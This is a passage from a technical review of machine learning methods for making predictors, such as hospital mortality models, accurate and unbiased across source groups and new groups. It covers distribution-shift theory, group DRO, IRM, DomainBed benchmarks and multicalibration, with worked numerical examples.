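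No training method can do much better in general. Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound of a constant times (G + log(1/δ))/k, which matches the upper bound except for the log²k factor. The lower bound applies to a slightly stricter threshold (anything below 26.3% in the example) and to a population with a few artificial groups added, some of which contain reversed outcomes. It would be false without an addition like this. For example, if no two hospitals shared any kind of patient, someone who knew all the possible hospitals could write a single predictor in advance that was best for each of them. They would need no source groups, although G could still be large.

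G is at most a constant times d log(1/α), and for some classes it is that large. Any class with finite VC dimension can therefore be learned across groups, given enough groups. For weighted sums of 30 inputs, with d = 31 and a margin of 5 points, d log(1/α) is about 93. But G can be much smaller if the groups are alike. Suppose there are four types of hospital, and every predictor's error at a hospital is within 2.5 points of its error at a typical hospital of the same type. Then G is at most 4, however flexible the class. This suggests recruiting across types of hospital, although the consortium would need evidence that hospitals within each type are this similar.

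### New groups with no assumed link to the old ones

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues do without random draws and accept the relative guarantee described earlier, a comparison with the worst member of a benchmark set. The strict benchmark contains every predictor in the class whose error is at most β in all k source groups. They assume only that at least one predictor has an error of at most α, lower than β, in every source group. The number of labelled source cases required in the worst case is then, up to constants and logarithms,

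β/(β − α)² × k × (d + log(1/δ))

The factor in front is 40 if α is 5% and β is 10%. If α stays at 5% and β is 6%, the factor is 600, because an error of 5% is harder to tell from 6% than from 10%.

The number of examples needed grows with dk, although for doing well in only the k source groups it grows with d + k. An example in the style of the proof shows why. Suppose that for each of the 20 source hospitals, the class contains 1,000 predictors with an error of 11% at that hospital and 5% at the other 19. One more predictor has an error of 5% everywhere. Picking one of the 20,001 predictors at random for each patient gives an error of about 5.3% at every source hospital, so someone who cares only about those hospitals does not need to find the one that has an error of 5% everywhere.

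Suppose that at the new hospital the flawless predictor is always right and each of the other predictors is right half the time. The random mixture then has an error of about 50%. Doing well requires identifying the flawless predictor, which means eliminating 1,000 rivals separately at each source hospital. Records from the other 19 hospitals don't help eliminate them, because those rivals do as well there as the flawless predictor.

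The cost falls if the benchmark also admits predictors that exceed β in up to a fraction γ of the source groups. The number of cases is then about

β/(β − α)² × (1/γ) × (d + log(1/δ))

which no longer depends on k. With 1,000 source hospitals and γ = 10%, a predictor needs to be rejected only if it fails at more than 100 of them. Thirty hospitals drawn at random will include at least one of those with a probability of about 96%. One of the paper's two algorithms uses this idea. It repeatedly picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of records, and notes which predictors have an error above the midpoint of α and β on that batch. It then chooses the predictor with the fewest such results.

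The relaxed benchmark includes more predictors, so the worst of them may do worse in the new group. If two of the 20 source hospitals are rural and γ is 10%, the benchmark can include predictors that fail at both rural hospitals. If the 21st hospital is also rural, the reduction in required data could come from disregarding the most relevant evidence.

Relaxing the benchmark also reduces the number of labelled records needed when the groups are random draws. The min-max rule, as first analysed, needs accurate estimates of every predictor's error at every source hospital, which takes about dk records in total. A predictor from the relaxed benchmark needs only about d/γ records, but the upper bound on the share of new groups in which it fails rises by at least γ. The number of hospitals still has to grow with G.

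One might expect a few labelled patients from the 21st hospital to reduce the need for source data. In the worst case they don't. Dwork and colleagues prove that the source requirement stays the same, up to a constant, until the number of labelled cases from the new group reaches about

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

When d = 50 and δ and ε are both 0.05, this is about 21,000 cases, roughly enough to train a predictor on the new hospital's records alone. If the benchmark predictors make no errors there, the number is about 1,100.

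This result applies to the hardest combination of groups and predictors, and a small sample may help a good deal in easier cases. It is also about training a predictor, not testing one. With 200 labelled patients, the 21st hospital could measure a finished predictor's accuracy to within about four percentage points if that accuracy is near 90%. That may be precise enough to reject the predictor.

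### The three rates for 20 hospitals

For d = 50, k = 20 and γ = 0.1, the rates are 70, 1,000 and 500. The table also shows these rates multiplied by their accuracy terms, with ε = 5 points, α = 5% and β = 10%. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Rate | Value | Accuracy term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do well in the 20 known groups | d + k | 70 | 1/ε² = 400 | 28,000 |
| Match the strict benchmark in any new group | dk | 1,000 | β/(β − α)² = 40 | 40,000 |
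| Match the relaxed benchmark in any new group | d/γ | 500 | β/(β − α)² = 40 | 20,000 |

The products are much closer together than the rates. The theory guarantees nothing about performance at the 21st hospital with 28,000 cases, and it guarantees only the comparison with the benchmark for the other two figures.

The 500 is also rounded. With 20 hospitals and γ = 0.1, a predictor may fail at two hospitals and is disqualified only if it fails at a third. The proofs therefore use the number of complete sets of three in 20, which is 6, instead of 1/γ = 10. This reduces the 500 to 300 and gives a product of 12,000. Relaxation matters more with many groups. For 200 hospitals, the three rates are 250, 10,000 and 500.

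A lower rate can require more cases. *Rural Readiness* shows that a rate of d + k is enough for the strict benchmark if β is more than twice α and the majority vote of any predictors in the class is also in the class. The accuracy term is then 1/(β − 2α)². With α at 5% and β at 15%, this gives 70 × 400 = 28,000 cases, while the general formula gives 1,000 × 15 = 15,000.

### What this means for large neural networks

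A weighted sum of 49 inputs with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 50. For a large neural network, d can be on the order of the number of weights or more. With d at 100 million and ε at 0.05, (d + k)/ε² is 40 billion cases, and adding 20 or 200 hospitals barely changes the total. This figure is no guide to how much data to collect, and the lower bounds don't show that a particular network needs that much, because they concern the hardest class with a given VC dimension.

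Zhang and colleagues prove a version of their result that replaces the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs on a sample of a given size. Rademacher complexity depends on the data, so it can be much lower than the VC dimension suggests. The term d/ε² becomes the sample size at which the complexity falls below a small multiple of ε. But if a network can still fit arbitrary labels on 100,000 cases, its complexity at that size is at its maximum, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The developers also need a limit on the complexity that holds for every mixture of the groups, and the highest complexity in any single group isn't enough to provide one.

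The domain shattering dimension is more promising in principle, because it can be small even for a very flexible network if the groups are alike. Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that it is generally hard to compute. Developers could train many networks and look for sets of hospitals on which every pattern of passes and failures occurs, but this would give only a lower limit on G, and the guarantee needs an upper limit.

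Developers can avoid the problem by training a network on separate data, freezing it, and using the source hospitals only to fit a last layer that weighs 49 of its outputs. The theory then applies only to that layer, so d is 50 again. But the guarantees are only relative to other predictors built on those outputs, and the assumption that one of them works well everywhere may be less plausible.

They could also train 100 networks, set them all aside, and use a fresh random sample of hospitals to choose one that passes everywhere. The chance that some network which would fail at a share p of all hospitals passes at all 20 is at most

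100 × (1 − p)²⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 32%, whereas p would be 14% for a single network fixed in advance. To bring p down to 5%, the developers would need 149 fresh hospitals, compared with 59 for a single network. These numbers don't depend on the size of the networks.

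## Training for the worst group and for new groups

However much data the consortium collects, its developers still have to choose a training method. Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the average error, so a group with few cases has little influence on the result. Methods that give small groups more influence have worked well when those groups are in the training data. Methods meant for new groups, such as the 21st hospital, have worked much less well. They look for relations that hold in every training group, because those relations may also hold in new ones.

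### Reweighting and balanced sampling

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training patients came from home and 100 from nursing homes. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each nursing-home patient by nine, so both groups count equally. Balanced sampling has much the same effect by drawing half of each training batch from each group. Undersampling discards 800 of the patients from home, leaving 100 in each group. All three methods need a group label for every training case.

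Undersampling discards data but can work surprisingly well. A balanced subset of the waterbird training set contains only 224 of its 4,795 images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for a network trained on such a subset, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all the images.

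Reweighting may have no effect on a very flexible network. If the network fits every training case perfectly, its loss on each case is zero and stays zero however heavily the case is weighted. Developers therefore have to stop training early or penalise large parameter values.

Fixed weights also don't account for differences in how hard the groups are to fit. Sagawa and colleagues tried balanced sampling on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised the rarest group and made the model worse on the others.

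### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It is a practical version of the min-max rule from the theory of new groups, and its objective is

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of model θ in group g)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If the developers use the source hospitals as the groups, a low worst-group loss also limits the loss at any new hospital that is a mixture of them.

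The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a case from a randomly chosen group and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that case, in proportion to the group's weight.
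5. Return to step 2.

With η = 1 and two groups of equal weight, a loss of 0.9 on a nursing-home patient and 0.1 on a patient from home would change the weights to 0.69 and 0.31. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them.

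Group DRO did little for most networks trained in the usual way, which is to continue until they fit the training data perfectly. By then the loss is almost zero in every group, so reweighting the groups again has little effect. Stopping training early changed the results. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new cases.

| Data | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
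|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs of faces) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A network can't fit all its training data if training stops early. ERM then loses accuracy on the rarest group, while group DRO loses a little on the other groups. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

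Small groups are also easier to overfit, so their training loss understates their loss on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant that the developers tune. On the waterbird pictures, with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

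Minimizing the highest group error works poorly when groups differ in noise. If no model can get below 15% error for nursing-home patients, a model that reaches 15% for them scores the same whether its error for patients from home is 5% or 14%. Developers could subtract an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing groups, but such estimates are rough.

### Retraining only the last layer

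The last layer of a neural network takes a weighted sum of features, the numbers in the network's internal representation. Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether spurious correlations harm the features or the last layer. They trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds, but 94% on pictures of the same kinds of birds against plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

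Their remedy is cheap:

1. Train the network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Take labelled cases that played no part in training, and cut every group down to the size of the smallest.
3. Discard the last layer, and fit a logistic regression to the features of these balanced cases. A penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

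Just Train Twice trains one model, finds the training cases that model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Only the held-out cases need group labels. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. The last, CivilComments, consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Method | Cases with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
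|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Undersampling | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO with far fewer group labels, but it can only reweight features the network has already learned. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the task was to identify the vehicle. The learned features contained enough information to identify the vehicle accurately when the digit matched it in 99% of training images, but not when the digit matched it in all of them.

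### What works without group labels

In many hospitals nobody knows which attribute to label. Just Train Twice trains without group labels by treating the first model's errors as the neglected group, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods still use group labels to choose their settings.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training over 10,000 models. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, then retrained it with the best combination using three random seeds. In their hardest test, the algorithms had no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups used outcomes as the groups instead, so "balanced" means, for example, equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

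The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last column averages the results for the three datasets whose test cases include groups absent from training.

| Method | All 12 datasets | CheXpert chest X-rays | Three datasets with new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 41.7% | 46.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 60.4% | 45.3% |
| Balanced sampling | 64.3% | 74.3% | 46.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 74.7% | 46.2% |
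| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 75.8% | 46.2% |

Without group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice was hardly better than ERM on average, and balancing the outcomes helped more. None of these methods helped on groups absent from training. A variant that retrains the last layer with weights for each outcome reached 48.0%, but this gain of 1.5 points is small given that the ERM result on one of the three datasets varied by about four points between seeds.

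Yang and colleagues explain this pattern by the type of shift. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 8% when the main problem was a spurious correlation and by about 12% when it was a rare outcome. When some groups were less common than others, rebalancing the last layer made no difference, but rebalancing while the network learned its features raised worst-group accuracy by about 1%. When groups were missing from training, rebalancing either part of the network slightly lowered worst-group accuracy.

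They also found that developers can choose settings and decide when to stop training without group labels, by picking the model with the highest accuracy in its worst outcome class. That model's worst-group accuracy is only 1.8 points below that of the best available choice. Picking the model with the highest overall accuracy instead leaves worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best, on average.

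Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy often goes with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients die. One model flags 20 of them along with 19 survivors, so about half its alarms are correct, but it misses 60% of the deaths. A rebalanced model flags 38 of those who die and 238 survivors. Its accuracy is about 75% both for patients who die and for those who survive, but only 14% of its alarms are correct. A hospital with few nurses to answer alarms may prefer the first model.

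### Invariant causal prediction

A predictor for a new group should ideally rely only on relations that don't change between groups. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed finding such relations by testing each subset of the inputs and rejecting it if its relation to the outcome differs between source groups.

Suppose the risk of death at a given blood pressure is the same at all 20 hospitals, but the risk in a given ward differs between hospitals. The subset containing only blood pressure passes, and any subset containing the ward fails. If the subset containing blood pressure and age also passes, the method selects blood pressure as a cause because it appears in both subsets that passed.

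The method relies on the strong assumption that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, while other things vary. If this holds and the records include the causes, the set of causes passes the test with high probability, and a predictor that uses them will also be right in new groups. The source groups must differ enough to reveal which inputs are unstable. If all 20 hospitals had the same death rate, even a subset with no inputs would pass, and the method would name no causes. The number of tests is another limitation, since 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets.

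Restricting a model to causes also removes useful information. A cough doesn't cause pneumonia, but a model that ignored coughs would be worse at detecting it. Suppose a model that uses the ward is 94% accurate where the source pattern holds and 80% accurate where it reverses, while a model without the ward is 90% accurate everywhere. The model without the ward has the higher average accuracy only if the pattern reverses at more than about 29% of new hospitals. Even if reversals are rarer, someone who needs a limit on the error at a particular hospital might still choose the model without the ward.

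### Invariant risk minimisation

For images, the inputs are pixels, and no single pixel is a cause of anything. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which dates from 2019, tries to learn features for which the same last layer is the best one in every group. Its practical version minimises the average over the source groups of

loss in the group + λ × (squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the last layer)

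The gradient is zero when no small change to the last layer would lower that group's loss. The constant λ sets how much weight training gives this condition relative to accuracy.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises the original guarantee: if the features and the last layer are both linear and the source groups are diverse enough, a predictor that is invariant across the source groups is invariant in all groups. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), the theorem requires roughly d − r + d/r source groups, where d is the number of inputs and r the number of independent features. If each group is a hospital, 30 inputs and five features would require data from about 31 hospitals.

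Rosenfeld and colleagues found a simpler condition in a model with invariant features, whose relation to the outcome is the same in every group, and environmental features, whose relation to the outcome changes between groups. They assume unlimited data from each source group, so any failure comes from the method rather than a small sample. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more source groups than environmental features.

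An example with two environmental inputs shows why. At hospital A, patients who die average 1 on the first input and 0.5 on the second. At hospital B, they average 0.5 and 1. Survivors have the same averages with the sign reversed, and the inputs vary equally around their averages. Each input has a different relation to death at the two hospitals, but at both hospitals the sum of the inputs averages 1.5 among patients who die. IRM therefore accepts the sum as a stable feature and uses it because it improves accuracy. At the 21st hospital, the sum could average −1.5 among patients who die. A third source hospital with averages of 1 and −1 would expose the problem, because no combination of the two inputs has the same relation to death at all three.

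By this result, 20 source hospitals protect against at most 19 environmental features. Medical images and detailed patient records could easily contain more. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few source hospitals, a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower error at every one of them than the best invariant predictor.

For nonlinear features, more groups may not help unless they nearly cover all the possibilities. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that draws a sphere around the typical patients of each source hospital. It uses only invariant features for patients inside a sphere and all the features, as ERM would, for everyone else. With 1,000 environmental features and spheres 22% wider than the typical patient's distance from the centre, fewer than one source patient in a trillion falls outside, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. But at a sufficiently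 different new hospital, nearly every patient falls outside the spheres, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features are strongly reversed there, almost all its predictions are wrong.

This proves that a low penalty is no evidence of invariance, but it doesn't prove that training would find such an odd predictor. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version can also fail on very simple problems, sometimes doing worse than ERM in new groups. They add that IRM is extremely sensitive to which cases happen to be in the sample.

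### DomainBed and well-tuned ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for new groups, each with results that seemed to beat ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine algorithms under the same conditions. Their test collection, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into groups such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out each group in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for every algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

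ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out groups, and the other eight methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%, with IRM at 66.0%. Group DRO, applied to the source groups, had the lowest average, although much of its deficit came from one dataset. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from a later version of DomainBed with 14 algorithms that the gains reported earlier came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

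Later improvements to ordinary training have raised the baseline further. *ERM++* (2023) follows DomainBed's procedure with several added training components, and reports a 15% advantage over DomainBed's ERM when both use vision transformers, a newer type of network. Other methods also improved when built on ERM++, so specialised methods can be combined with better ordinary training. Dwork and colleagues still describe carefully tuned ERM as highly competitive on standard benchmarks in their 2026 review.

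In DomainBed, the recommended method of choosing settings, leaving out whole source groups, gave ERM an average accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 67.0% when a random sample of cases from all the source groups was used. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three groups, so holding out one for the test and another for choosing settings leaves a single group for training. Across the other six datasets, the difference is 0.8 points. A consortium with 20 hospitals would lose a much smaller share of its training data by leaving one out.

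### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

ERM may do well on these benchmarks because they are poorly suited to testing the alternatives. A method that discards unstable relations can help only if some of those relations break in the new group. If they all still hold, the method discards useful information and will look worse than ERM. In many image datasets, accuracy in new groups is linearly related to source accuracy, which suggests that relying on spurious correlations often does not reduce accuracy in those groups.

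Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether some of their own datasets were realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) proposes a method that was only competitive in average accuracy across groups but beat every alternative in the worst group. The paper calls for more real datasets that show worst-case behaviour.

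Colored MNIST allows a partial test of this objection. It consists of handwritten digits in two colours, and the relation between colour and label differs between groups and reverses in one. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out groups.

| How the researchers chose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases from the source groups | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one source group at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
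| Labelled cases from the new group | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With settings chosen on the new group, IRM was 11.7 points better than ERM on this dataset and 1.8 points worse on average on the other six. So the critics are right that a benchmark without harmful shifts can hide a method's benefits. But IRM's large advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the settings without labelled cases from the new group, and the 21st hospital has no such cases.

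This is one artificial dataset, and better rules for choosing settings may exist. Harmful shifts also occur in real data, including the tissue slides and the OODSelect subsets. But a hospital has little reason to use a more complex method until one beats well-tuned ERM under such shifts with settings chosen only on source groups.

### Does large-scale pretraining close the gaps?

Developers first trained most of these networks on a large general collection of images or text (pretraining), then continued training them on the data for the task. Yang and colleagues compared three increasingly large collections of images for pretraining, and found consistent and significant gains in worst-group accuracy with each increase in size. Pretraining with labelled images mostly did better than pretraining without labels.

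Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap, because accuracy in the other groups may have risen just as much. Among the land-use models that Li and colleagues tested on the later satellite images, the heavily pretrained CLIP WiSE-FT was five to seven points more accurate in Africa than the other three. But it was still 18 points less accurate there than overall, compared with 20 to 22 points for the others. The models also differed in other ways, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

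Pretraining also makes held-out-group tests harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's definition of a new group doesn't address pretrained networks. If the pretraining data included sketches, a test on sketches doesn't measure performance on an unseen kind of image. A hospital that buys a pretrained model should ask whether the pretraining data included records from any of the test hospitals.

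For tables of hospital data, there is less reason to expect pretraining to close gaps. Pretraining can reduce variance and supply better features, but it can't reduce the noise from missing inputs.

### Choosing a method

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, tried to automate this choice. They built many training sets with different amounts of spurious correlation, covariate shift and label shift, and recorded how well five methods did on each: ERM, group DRO, undersampling, oversampling (repeating cases from small groups) and an adjustment that enforces a wider margin for small groups. They then trained a model to predict, from a dataset's size and amounts of shift, which methods would come within five points of the lowest worst-group error. On unseen datasets, the model's choices produced lower errors than always using any single method. The groups were combinations of an outcome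 and a known attribute, so the tool offers little guidance for a new hospital.

Developers who know what differs between groups can correct for it directly. *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how age, sex and head movement affect brain scans at each source site. It combines these estimates, giving more weight to sites that agree with the others, and uses the result to correct scans from a new site. In tests that left out one site at a time, accuracy was up to 10.3% higher in relative terms than with competing methods, for example 66% instead of 60%. The correction is imperfect because the new site's effects remain unknown.

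The table matches training methods to causes.

| Cause of the gap | What to try | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| A known spurious correlation | Last-layer retraining, or group DRO with early stopping | On held-out cases for last-layer retraining; on all training cases for group DRO |
| A rare outcome, or a spurious correlation nobody can name | Balance the outcomes when training the last layer, and choose settings by accuracy in the worst outcome class | None |
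| A group with few cases but no spurious correlation | Collect more cases, or use balanced sampling for the whole network and expect a small gain | On all training cases |
| Noise | Record further inputs, since no training method will help | On enough cases to measure the gap |
| A new group with a known technical difference | Correct for that difference before training | The source of each case |
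| A new group with unknown differences | Well-tuned ERM, starting from a pretrained network if one is suitable | The source of each case, for held-out-group tests |

Whichever training method they choose, developers should also train an ERM model with the same network, try the same number of hyperparameter settings for both, and compare the two on held-out groups. If the new method is tuned more, its gain over ERM may only reflect the extra tuning.

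## Unbiased predictions across many groups as a route to new ones

No training method guarantees the 21st hospital an accurate model, but an accurate average prediction is easier to guarantee. If the hospital only needs to know what share of its patients will die, so that it can plan its intensive-care beds, it can average the model's predicted risks over all its patients. That average can be right even if the model is often wrong about individuals. Developers can prepare the model for this use with source data alone, by removing its bias in a large family of groups.

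### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let f(x) be the predicted probability of death, and let y be 1 for patients who die and 0 for the rest. Let C be a family of functions that assign a weight c(x) to each patient. In the simplest case, c describes a group, with weight 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α if

|E[c(x) (y − f(x))]| ≤ α, for every c in C

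Multicalibration requires the same at each predicted value v:

|E[c(x) (y − v), counting only patients with f(x) = v]| ≤ α, for every c in C and every v

(Some papers limit the sum of these biases over all values of v.) *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a form of discrimination. A bank could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated there, but they would hurt the members who are likely to repay. If the bank's records can identify those members, a rich enough family C includes them as a group, and multicalibration requires the predictions for that group to be right on average too.

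The tolerance α limits a group's bias multiplied by its share of the population. If α is one percentage point, the average prediction for a group that makes up 5% of patients can still be off by 20 points.

The following model uses two features, age and residence.

| Patients | Share of source data | Predicted risk | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home, under 80 | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| From home, 80 or over | 20% | 10% | 6% |
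| From nursing homes, under 80 | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| From nursing homes, 80 or over | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Let C contain three groups: everyone, patients aged 80 or over, and nursing-home patients. In each of the last two groups, the average prediction and the death rate are both 14%. The model is therefore multiaccurate with a tolerance of zero, although it is wrong about all four kinds of patient. It isn't multicalibrated, because only 6% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die.

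### Find a bias, correct it, repeat

The usual algorithm is a form of boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many small corrections. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, describe a general version:

1. Start with any predictor f, and set aside calibration and validation cases from the source groups.
2. On the calibration cases, fit a simple model, called the auditor, to the residuals y − f(x). The auditor might be a small decision tree or a linear regression, and its output is a candidate weight function c.
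3. On the validation cases, measure how strongly c is related to the residuals.
4. If the relation is stronger than the tolerance, add a multiple of c to f, keep all predictions between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop.

For multicalibration, the auditor also searches within ranges of the predicted risk.

Suppose the first predictor gives every patient in the table a risk of 8.4%. Patients aged 80 or over have a death rate of 14%, so the algorithm adds 5.6 points to their predictions. It then raises the predictions for nursing-home patients, which are too low, and continues correcting groups in this way. If it can correct only the three groups in C, it ends up with the predictions in the table.

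The process stops because every correction lowers the mean squared error. If a group has a share s of the patients and its predictions are too low by b on average, adding b to them lowers the error by sb². The algorithm corrects a group only when sb is greater than α, so the error falls by more than α² each time. The number of corrections therefore can't exceed the initial error divided by α². If the algorithm starts by predicting 8.4% for everyone, the initial error is 0.077, so a tolerance of one percentage point (α = 0.01) allows at most about 770 corrections. In *HappyMap*, Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) prove a similar limit for general weights and for other measures of bias, including the ones that produce prediction intervals.

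### The data needed for a large family

The number of cases grows slowly with the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking one finished predictor on the 431 groups defined earlier takes about 2.6 times as many cases as checking it on one. Training takes more data than checking, because each correction depends on the results of earlier ones. If developers draw fresh validation cases for every correction, the requirement grows with the number of corrections. Ye and Li's bound for reusing the same cases is proportional to

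(VC dimension of the auditor's family + log(number of corrections / δ)) / α²

Multicalibration can require more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the total bias over all predicted values in the worst group, and shows that keeping it below ε takes about 1/ε³ cases. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because predicting the estimated average outcome for everyone is enough. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, while 1/ε² is still enough for a short fixed list.

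Some families of groups, such as those defined by all small decision trees, are too large to search group by group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches such a family by empirical risk minimization (ERM) and needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the family's VC dimension. With unlimited computing time, about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases would be enough. For d = 50 and ε = 0.05, the algorithm needs 400,000 cases, compared with 28,000 with unlimited computing time, ignoring constants and logarithms. At least when d is larger than about 1/ε, this gap is unavoidable for algorithms that can search the family only through a reasonable number of ERM runs.

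Okoroafor also proves that for some families of groups, measuring an existing predictor's multicalibration error is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated predictor. A hospital that buys a predictor may therefore be unable to verify that it is multicalibrated for a very large family, though it can always check a short list of groups.

### Universal adaptability

Under covariate shift, the average bias at a new hospital is the source bias with each patient weighted by the density ratio w(x):

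E_new[y − f(x)] = E_source[w(x) (y − f(x))]

The right-hand side is exactly what multiaccuracy limits. If w belongs to C, the average predicted risk at the new hospital is within α of its death rate. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, gave this property its name, because a single predictor works for every new group whose density ratio is in the family. The developers don't need to know in advance which group that will be. (The paper writes "multicalibration" throughout, but its main theorem needs only multiaccuracy.)

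If w is outside the family, one can compare it with any c inside:

|E_new[y − f(x)]| ≤ α + E_source|w(x) − c(x)| × (largest bias for any kind of patient)

The guarantee thus weakens gradually as the density ratio gets further from the family. The table shows the two-feature model applied to two new hospitals, where each kind of patient has the same death rate as in the source data.

| | Hospital 1: share | Density ratio | Hospital 2: share | Density ratio |
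|---|---|---|---|---|
| From home, under 80 | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| From home, 80 or over | 35% | 1.75 | 10% | 0.5 |
| From nursing homes, under 80 | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| From nursing homes, 80 or over | 35% | 1.75 | 70% | 3.5 |
| **Average predicted risk** | 11.2% | | 14.8% | |
| **Death rate** | 11.2% | | 17.0% | |

Hospital 1 has many more old patients, but its density ratio depends only on age. The ratio is 0.5 for everyone, plus 1.25 for patients aged 80 or over. The model is unbiased for both groups, so it is unbiased for any weighted sum of them, and its prediction of 11.2% is exactly right.

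Hospital 2 mostly admits old patients from nursing homes, and no weighted sum of the three groups reproduces its density ratio. The closest sum that matches the ratio for the other three kinds of patient gives old nursing-home patients a weight of 0.75 instead of 3.5. These patients make up 20% of the source data, so the average difference in weights is 0.2 × 2.75 = 0.55. The model's largest bias for any kind of patient is 4 points, so the bound is 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 points, which equals the gap between 14.8% and 17.0%.

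Adding old nursing-home patients to C as a fourth group would solve the problem. A model is then unbiased in all four groups only if it predicts the correct risk for all four kinds of patient, and such a model is right at both hospitals. With 30 inputs instead of two, there are too many intersections to include them all. Ye and Li recommend an auditor that reflects the expected shifts if developers know them, and a flexible one, such as a tree, if they don't.

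No family helps with types of patients who are absent from the source data, because their density ratio is infinite and the identity above no longer holds.

### Correct averages and individual accuracy

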